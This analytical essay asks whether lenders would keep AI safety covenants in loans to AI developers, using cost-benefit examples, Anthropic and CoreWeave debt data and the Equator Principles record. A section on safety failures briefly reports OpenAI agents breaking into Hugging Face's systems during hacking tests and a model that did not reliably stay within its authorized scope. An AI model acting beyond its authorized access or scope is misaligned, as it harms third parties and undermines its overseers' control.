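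The article doesn't name a loan that contains these terms, and the firm thinks AI-focused drafting is unlikely to become a uniform market standard soon.

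## Whether safety covenants would survive competition among AI lenders

A safety covenant would cost the borrower something, and most of the people it protected would have no part in the loan. Lenders gave up maintenance covenants that protected their own money, so there is reason to doubt that they would hold on to a clause like this. The pessimistic argument has five premises:

1. Lenders compete for AI deals, so a lender that insists on the clause may lose the borrower.
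2. The clause costs the borrower time or freedom.
3. Most of the harm from unsafe AI falls on outsiders, so lenders gain little by preventing it.
4. Lenders can't act together to insist on the clause.
5. No rule compels them to.

If all five are true, AI loans will have no safety covenants, or only loose ones. The argument depends most on whether a covenant is worth more to the lenders than it costs the borrower. If it is, a lender can keep it by cutting the interest rate, whatever its rivals do.

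### A $10bn loan

Suppose an AI developer borrows $10bn, and a safety covenant costs it $30m a year in audits, staff and slower work, or 0.30% of the loan. The lenders think the covenant lowers the yearly chance of a default caused by a safety failure by 0.5 percentage points. They would lose 40% of their money in such a default, so the covenant is worth $10bn × 0.5% × 40% = $20m a year to them, or 0.20% of the loan.

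A lender could cut the interest rate by up to 0.20 percentage points in return for the clause. The developer would still be 0.10 points worse off than with a rival lender that didn't ask for the clause, so it would choose the rival. The clause could survive if a law required it, a customer or guarantor covered the remaining $10m a year, or a lender accepted a lower return because it wanted AI to be safe.

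The result is sensitive to the numbers.

| Change to the example | Worth to lenders | Cost to borrower | Does the clause pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $30m | No |
| The clause costs half as much | $20m | $15m | Yes |
| It cuts the chance of default by 1 point | $40m | $30m | Yes |
| It cuts the chance of default by 0.1 points | $4m | $30m | No |
| Lenders lose 64% in a default | $32m | $30m | Yes, barely |
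| The loan is $20bn and the cost is the same | $40m | $30m | Yes |
| A guarantor covers 90% of any loss | $2m | $30m | No |

With everything else unchanged, the clause breaks even if it cuts the chance of default by 0.75 percentage points, if lenders lose 60% in a default, or if the loan is $15bn. The 64% loss matches the recovery of 36 cents on the dollar that J.P. Morgan's asset managers reported for leveraged loans in 2026, but nobody knows whether lenders to an AI developer would recover as much.

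The half-point cut in yearly default risk is the weakest number in the example, because no one has measured how much a safety clause reduces defaults. Investors in October 2026 put the chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations above 60%, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. If that means within five years, the usual term of default insurance, it is about 17% a year. Half a point would be only 3% of that risk, and lenders this worried about default would use their bargaining power to get cash tests and collateral instead. An investment-grade company's yearly chance of default is normally well under half a point, so no clause could lower it by that much. A safety covenant makes most sense to lenders when a borrower is sound enough that its finances aren't their main worry but weak enough that an accident could bankrupt it.

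### Why scarce money mostly raises the price

Lenders may give up clauses even when competition doesn't force them to. Lenders to AI companies had the upper hand by the autumn of 2026, but they still had to choose what to ask for. In the example, the clause costs the borrower $30m a year but is worth only $20m a year to the lenders. Lenders that could get another $30m a year out of the borrower would do better to take it as interest.

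If a safety covenant is worth less to all the lenders together than it costs the borrower, even a single lender with no rivals would leave it out, so the pessimist doesn't need to assume competition. For the same reason, a shortage of money won't produce a safety covenant by itself.

Anthropic's debt fits this pattern. In June 2026 investors accepted 8.5% on the junior part of a $35bn financing for chips that Anthropic would rent, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) reported that junior debt from its financings had traded at yields above 10% after Anthropic listed its shares in November. Craig Manchuck, a bond fund manager at Osterweis Capital Management, said investors would look at any Anthropic debt deal "with a suspicious eye". He wanted to know the right price for a company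 that had committed to spend about $900bn.

The one exception is a weak company, which extra interest can itself push into default. At yields of 15% to 16%, like those on some of CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026, lenders may gain little by asking for more. Limits on the borrower's behaviour are then worth relatively more, though lenders would probably start with limits on spending.

It is also unclear whether lenders will keep their bargaining power. Private lending funds raised 35% more money in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. But the same article cites an estimate by the investment firm Carlyle that private credit may have to supply roughly $1tn for AI computing, more than half of what the private credit industry now manages. If Carlyle is right, money could stay scarce for AI borrowers even when other companies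 can borrow easily.

### What the clause would cost a developer

The $30m could be much too high or much too low, depending on what the developer has to do. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus by the blogger thezvi. That is about $183m a day, so a $30m audit would equal roughly four hours' revenue.

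A delayed release could cost far more. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Suppose a safety covenant delayed a release and cost Anthropic 1% of one quarter's revenue, or $168m. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud computing contracts, so nearly all of the lost revenue would come out of profit. For the covenant to be worth as much to the lenders on a $10bn loan as it cost Anthropic, it would have to cut the yearly chance of default by more than four percentage points.

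A developer gives up less by promising lenders a safety practice it already follows, and AI companies have endorsed some limits. The leaders of six technology companies accepted outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will also let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

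Suppose there is a one-in-four chance each year that the developer would drop the practice if the loan didn't require it. The clause then costs the developer $7.5m a year on average and is worth $5m to the lenders. That narrows the gap from $10m to $2.5m, which the developer might accept for the sake of its reputation. But the developer is most likely to want to drop the practice when its rivals have done so, and keeping it would then cost far more than $30m. An endorsement therefore helps more in getting the developer to sign the clause than in getting it to comply.

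An AI company that will slow down only if others do might accept a safety covenant that applied only while its main rivals' loans contained the same covenant. A single lender could arrange that only if it lent to all of them.

### When safety failures cost lenders money

Safety failures have begun to cost AI companies money, which is the best reason to think lenders have a substantial stake in safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves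 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

A lender cares about these events only if they make the borrower less able to repay. Anthropic had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and about $70bn of its spending commitments fall due in the year from November. It could have paid those commitments without any revenue, even before it sold shares. A two-week pause would barely affect its lenders. A default would take something much worse, such as a long government ban or a huge damages award.

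Companies that supply the developers have less cash to fall back on. CoreWeave's shares fell in December on the report that OpenAI, one of its main customers, would miss its revenue target. The shelved release may have contributed to the shortfall, in which case a safety problem at OpenAI had already hurt CoreWeave's investors. Lenders to data center companies may therefore lose more from a safety failure than lenders to the developer, although only the developer can prevent it.

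Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Damages on that scale could bankrupt the company, so its lenders would bear some of the cost of the harm to outsiders. But lenders on a $10bn loan can lose at most $10bn, whether the accident costs everyone else $20bn or $2tn, so they have a reason to make ruinous accidents rarer but not to make the worst ones less severe. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would do equally badly if AI killed everyone.

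Suppose the clause in the example also makes an accident that would cost outsiders $50bn half a percentage point less likely each year. The clause would then be worth $250m a year to them, more than eight times what it costs the developer, but competing lenders would still drop it.

Customers are the outsiders best placed to pay the missing $10m. More than 1,900 of them each brought Anthropic at least $1m of revenue in the year to September 2026, and if they split the sum equally, each would pay about $5,300. But a customer would benefit from the clause whether or not it paid, so most would leave the others to pay. A few very large customers could instead require the safety practice in their own contracts, and the lenders would then lose nothing by asking for it too.

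### Many loans that depend on the same few companies

The $10bn example involves one loan, but many lenders can depend on the same developer. In a November 2026 working paper, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modelled what happens when an expansion of AI infrastructure disappoints. Private losses were roughly 30% smaller when they assumed a missed payment by one key company didn't spread to others, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. The model doesn't estimate how likely such a crisis is.

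Suppose five groups of lenders each have $10bn at risk if the same developer fails. Together they would gain $100m a year from a safety covenant that costs the developer $30m. Each group could give up $6m of interest to pay for it and receive protection worth $20m. But any group would do better if the other four paid, so the covenant might never be written. The premise that lenders can't act together matters in this case because the covenant is worth its cost to the lenders as a whole but not to any one group paying alone.

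The obvious reply is that few parties are involved. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at Citadel Securities, told Bloomberg that much of the risk in AI debt comes back to "the same handful of investment-grade backstop providers". One of them, the chipmaker Broadcom, backed most of Anthropic's $35bn chip financing and announced another deal worth $63bn in late October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026).

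A guarantor can have a much stronger motive than the lenders to insist on safety covenants. In the $35bn financing, investors in about $4.4bn of junior debt bear the risk that Anthropic can't pay, and Broadcom guarantees the rest. If a safety failure destroyed 40% of the value of the package, or $14bn, the junior investors would lose their $4.4bn and Broadcom would lose about $9.6bn.

| Party | Loss in the default | Yearly value of cutting its chance by half a point |
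|---|---|---|
| Senior lenders, owed $30.6bn | None, if Broadcom pays | None |
| Junior investors, owed $4.4bn | $4.4bn | $22m |
| Broadcom | $9.6bn | $48m |

Broadcom could also ask for favorable terms in return for its guarantee. The senior debt paid 5.75%, 2.75 points less than the junior debt, although part of that difference reflects senior lenders being repaid first. But Broadcom supplies Anthropic's chips, so it would lose sales if a safety clause slowed Anthropic down.

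Large banks have a similar conflict. Morgan Stanley led the group that raised Anthropic's credit line to $15bn in September 2026, and a few such banks could in principle ask every developer for the same terms. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cites a Financial Times report from the same month that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which were advising Anthropic and OpenAI on their share sales, were lobbying the rating agencies to give both companies investment-grade ratings. A bank that insisted on an unwelcome clause would risk losing this advisory work as well as the loan. The evidence on revolvers suggests that a covenant is easier to enforce when there are few lenders, but having few lenders doesn't give them a reason to ask for one.

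Lenders can refuse the same thing without an agreement if each has its own reason. Many limit how much they will lend against any single company. In early 2026, lenders balked at financing the expansion of a data center complex in Abilene, Texas, with Oracle as the tenant, according to Hindustan Times' *Oracle's Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*. The developer, Crusoe, leased it to Microsoft instead. If enough banks wrote a safety standard into their own credit policies, they could have the same influence over who gets computing power, although the limits on Oracle lasted because they protected the banks' own money.

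### Rules that reach lenders indirectly

No US rule requires lenders to include safety covenants, and two of the three bank regulators have withdrawn their guidance on leveraged lending. But some laws affect loan terms without mentioning them.

A law can bind the developer directly, as the Illinois audit requirement will from 2028. A loan covenant requiring the same audit would then cost almost nothing, but it would add little beyond giving lenders a remedy and keeping the duty in force under the loan if the state repealed the law.

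Laws that make lenders pay have a stronger effect. US banks added export-control terms to their loan for Bridge Data Centres because they feared being punished themselves. Similarly, under environmental law, the cost of cleaning up a polluted site can rank ahead of a bank's claim on a bankrupt company, and in some cases the bank itself can be sued. If a law put the victims of an AI accident ahead of lenders, and their claims raised the lenders' loss from 40% to 60%, the covenant in the $10bn example would break even without anyone ordering lenders to include it.

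### The Equator Principles

Banks have already tried a shared standard for clauses that mostly protect outsiders. The Equator Principles are voluntary rules for managing environmental and social risks in loans for large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. Campaigners had been attacking banks for financing destructive projects, and Citi drafted the rules partly in response to the Rainforest Action Network's criticism of US banks. The first banks adopted them in June 2003.

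A bank that signs up to the Equator Principles puts each project in one of three categories. Category A covers potentially serious harm that is irreversible, diverse or unprecedented, and category C covers little or no harm. Projects in categories A and B need an assessment and a plan for managing the risks. Later steps include covenants in the loan agreement and independent monitoring. The rules cover project finance for projects that cost $10m or more, and some company loans tied to a single project. According to the Equator Principles website, full members must have an independent review of their own procedures at least every three years.

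Many competing banks joined, which would be unexpected if the pessimistic argument were right. Membership grew from about ten in 2003 to 92 in 37 countries by early 2018 and 138 in 38 countries by January 2023.

Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, studied 18,729 cases in which institutions worked together on project loans between 2003 and 2014. Institutions under the most pressure from partners that had already adopted a set of voluntary rules were 33% more likely to adopt them than those under the least. Members had reason to recruit their partners because a larger membership made the rules more credible, and successful voluntary rules would give governments less reason to impose their own. Public campaigns also led banks to join, except for the very largest.

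This peer pressure depended on banks meeting repeatedly in the groups that make project loans. Much of the money for AI comes from bond investors and funds, which seldom negotiate together in that way.

Banks may also have joined because it cost them little. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that members were larger than other banks and that shareholders did not react badly when a bank joined, and concluded that banks used membership to signal responsible conduct. An early study, *Banking on Sustainability*, found that ABN AMRO, Barclays and Citigroup had built the rules into their credit policies and staff training, but that the rules still had the structural weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. In 2019 Contreras and colleagues knew of no study showing whether the rules had advanced sustainable development.

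Amiram, Gavious and colleagues later found stronger evidence of an effect in *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*. They studied ordinary company loans rather than project finance, because the banks had extended the same environmental checks to other lending. Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and J.P. Morgan joined at different times between 2003 and 2006. Using 17,643 loans made between 2001 and 2007, they compared how each bank's loans changed after it joined with how loans changed at banks that joined later or never did.

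Interest margins, which averaged 2.13 percentage points, fell by about 0.45 points more at the banks that joined than at those that did not. Contrary to the pessimistic argument, the fall was larger where lenders competed harder. Amiram and colleagues think the environmental checks lowered lenders' risk and that competition made the banks pass the savings on to borrowers.

Environmental covenants also became more common and stricter. The average loan had about one, and loans from banks that had joined gained roughly half a covenant more than other loans did. The banks asked more often for pollution reports, audits and cleanups. A year after the loan, borrowers' emissions scores were about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. Large buyout borrowers were getting rid of maintenance covenants over the same period, so lenders can add one kind of covenant while giving up another.

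But the fall in margins looks too large for the covenants alone to have caused it. If lenders lose 40% in a default, a clause must cut the chance of default by more than a full percentage point a year to justify a margin 0.45 points lower. The fall was 0.20 to 0.35 points in stricter tests, which compared loans to the same companies or followed companies that borrowed from the same bank before and after it joined. Even a fall of 0.20 points would require a half-point cut in the annual chance of default, the same as in the $10bn example. Cleaner companies choosing these banks may explain part of the fall.

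Amiram and colleagues reply that this sorting is part of how the clauses work, because a polluter won't accept terms that a clean company can easily meet. Lenders might sort careful AI developers from careless ones in the same way, though there are only a handful of large developers. The findings on covenants are less certain than those on margins, since the researchers could read the full terms of only 1,340 loans.

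Even if environmental covenants pay for themselves, safety covenants might not. A polluted site can cost the bank money through cleanup claims, and AI lenders don't yet face anything comparable. Also, in countries with strong institutions, including the US, the environmental lending rules mainly require a project to follow national law. If AI lenders copied them, a data center in the US would have to meet few AI safety standards beyond those already in US law.

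In March 2024 the same four US banks, JPMorgan, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, were no longer signatories to the Equator Principles (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024), though all four said the principles would continue to inform their decisions. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* reported that they left after changes to the group's governance and membership rules, while Republicans were pressing banks over environmental and social policies. It is hard to tell which mattered more. Either way, banks that had belonged for about 20 years could leave when membership became awkward.

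The banks' departure didn't cancel the covenants in their existing loans, because those are contracts with the borrowers. Each bank's own policy now determines the terms of its new loans, and how much membership had mattered depends on whether those terms have since loosened.

Under the remaining rules, members also pledge to choose their loan terms independently and, to comply with competition law, never to propose a collective boycott of any client, sector or project. AI lenders could probably share a model safety covenant if each decided independently whether to use it, but a joint refusal to lend to any developer that rejected it would be much riskier under competition law.

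### Waivers when repayment looks safe

Lenders that win a safety covenant can still waive it for a fee. Suppose the developer in the example asks for a one-year waiver so that it can release a model before an audit is finished. Complying would cost it $30m, and the lenders' protection is worth $20m. If the developer pays them $25m, each side is $5m better off than if the lenders had enforced the covenant. The people an accident would harm get nothing and have no vote. Waiving a financial covenant does less harm to outsiders, because most of the losses fall on the parties to the negotiation.

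Amiram and colleagues found that loans with environmental covenants were more likely to be renegotiated or ended early after a bank joined the Equator Principles. They take this as evidence that the banks enforced the clauses, but a renegotiation can loosen a covenant as well as tighten it, and a borrower may end a loan early because it has found a better one. The improvement in emissions scores is better evidence that borrowers changed their behavior.

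Some protections end automatically when a borrower looks strong. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's $15bn credit line comes with guarantees and collateral, which the lenders must release if two of the three main rating agencies rate the company investment grade. In November, fund managers expected a rating one or two notches below investment grade. These terms make sense for collateral, which lenders need less as a borrower gets stronger.

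A safety covenant with the same release would end when the developer became financially strong, possibly when it could afford to train its most capable models. Lenders could avoid this by excluding the safety covenant from the release and requiring every lender to agree to a waiver. But Serta's lenders had a rule that strong and got around it through a different clause. A developer with plenty of cash can also cancel its credit line, which would end the covenant.

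### Which clauses would last longest

The clauses below are ranked from most to least likely to last. The ranking is a judgment based on what each clause would cost, how it would benefit lenders themselves, and what happened to similar terms in ordinary loans.

| Rank | Clause | Cost to the developer | Lenders' own reason to want it | How it would probably weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a law that can punish the lender, such as chip export rules | Small, since the law applies anyway | Avoiding penalties | The government changes the law |
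| 2 | Report serious safety incidents | Small | Early warning of trouble | The definition of an incident narrows |
| 3 | No new money while an incident is unresolved | None until there is an incident | Not lending more in a crisis | It lapses once the developer has drawn the loan |
| 4 | Yearly outside audit | Moderate | Evidence about the developer's controls | The developer writes an easier standard to be audited against |
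| 5 | Certificate before training or releasing a more capable model | High when a release is due | Only if an accident could threaten repayment | A high capability level, or paid waivers |
| 6 | Safeguards always in place, with a default if they are not | High all the time | The same | Lenders drop it from new loans |

Reporting ranks high because a small reduction in default risk would cover its cost. If it cost $1m a year on the $10bn loan, it would break even by cutting the chance of default by 0.025 percentage points. Lenders also need the information for ordinary credit reasons, although a developer may resist telling a large group of funds about a security failure.

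The ban on new money resembles conditions that AI lenders already use. CoreWeave, for example, must have its equipment delivered before it can draw on a loan. The ban ranks below reporting because it offers no protection after the borrower has drawn on the loan for the last time.

The audit covenant ranks in the middle because it will cost little once the Illinois requirement takes effect, but until then it depends on voluntary promises like those in the White House accord.

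The certificate ranks above the permanent duty because, like an incurrence covenant, it restricts the developer only when the developer takes a particular step. But when the developer wants to release the model, a waiver will be worth a lot of money to it, and it will have to pay only the lenders to get one.

The clauses that would protect outsiders most are near the bottom of the ranking. A certificate would rank higher if a law required one before release, because developers would have to get it anyway. It would also rank higher if a guarantor such as Broadcom made it a condition of its guarantee, because the developer could no longer avoid the requirement by paying its lenders.
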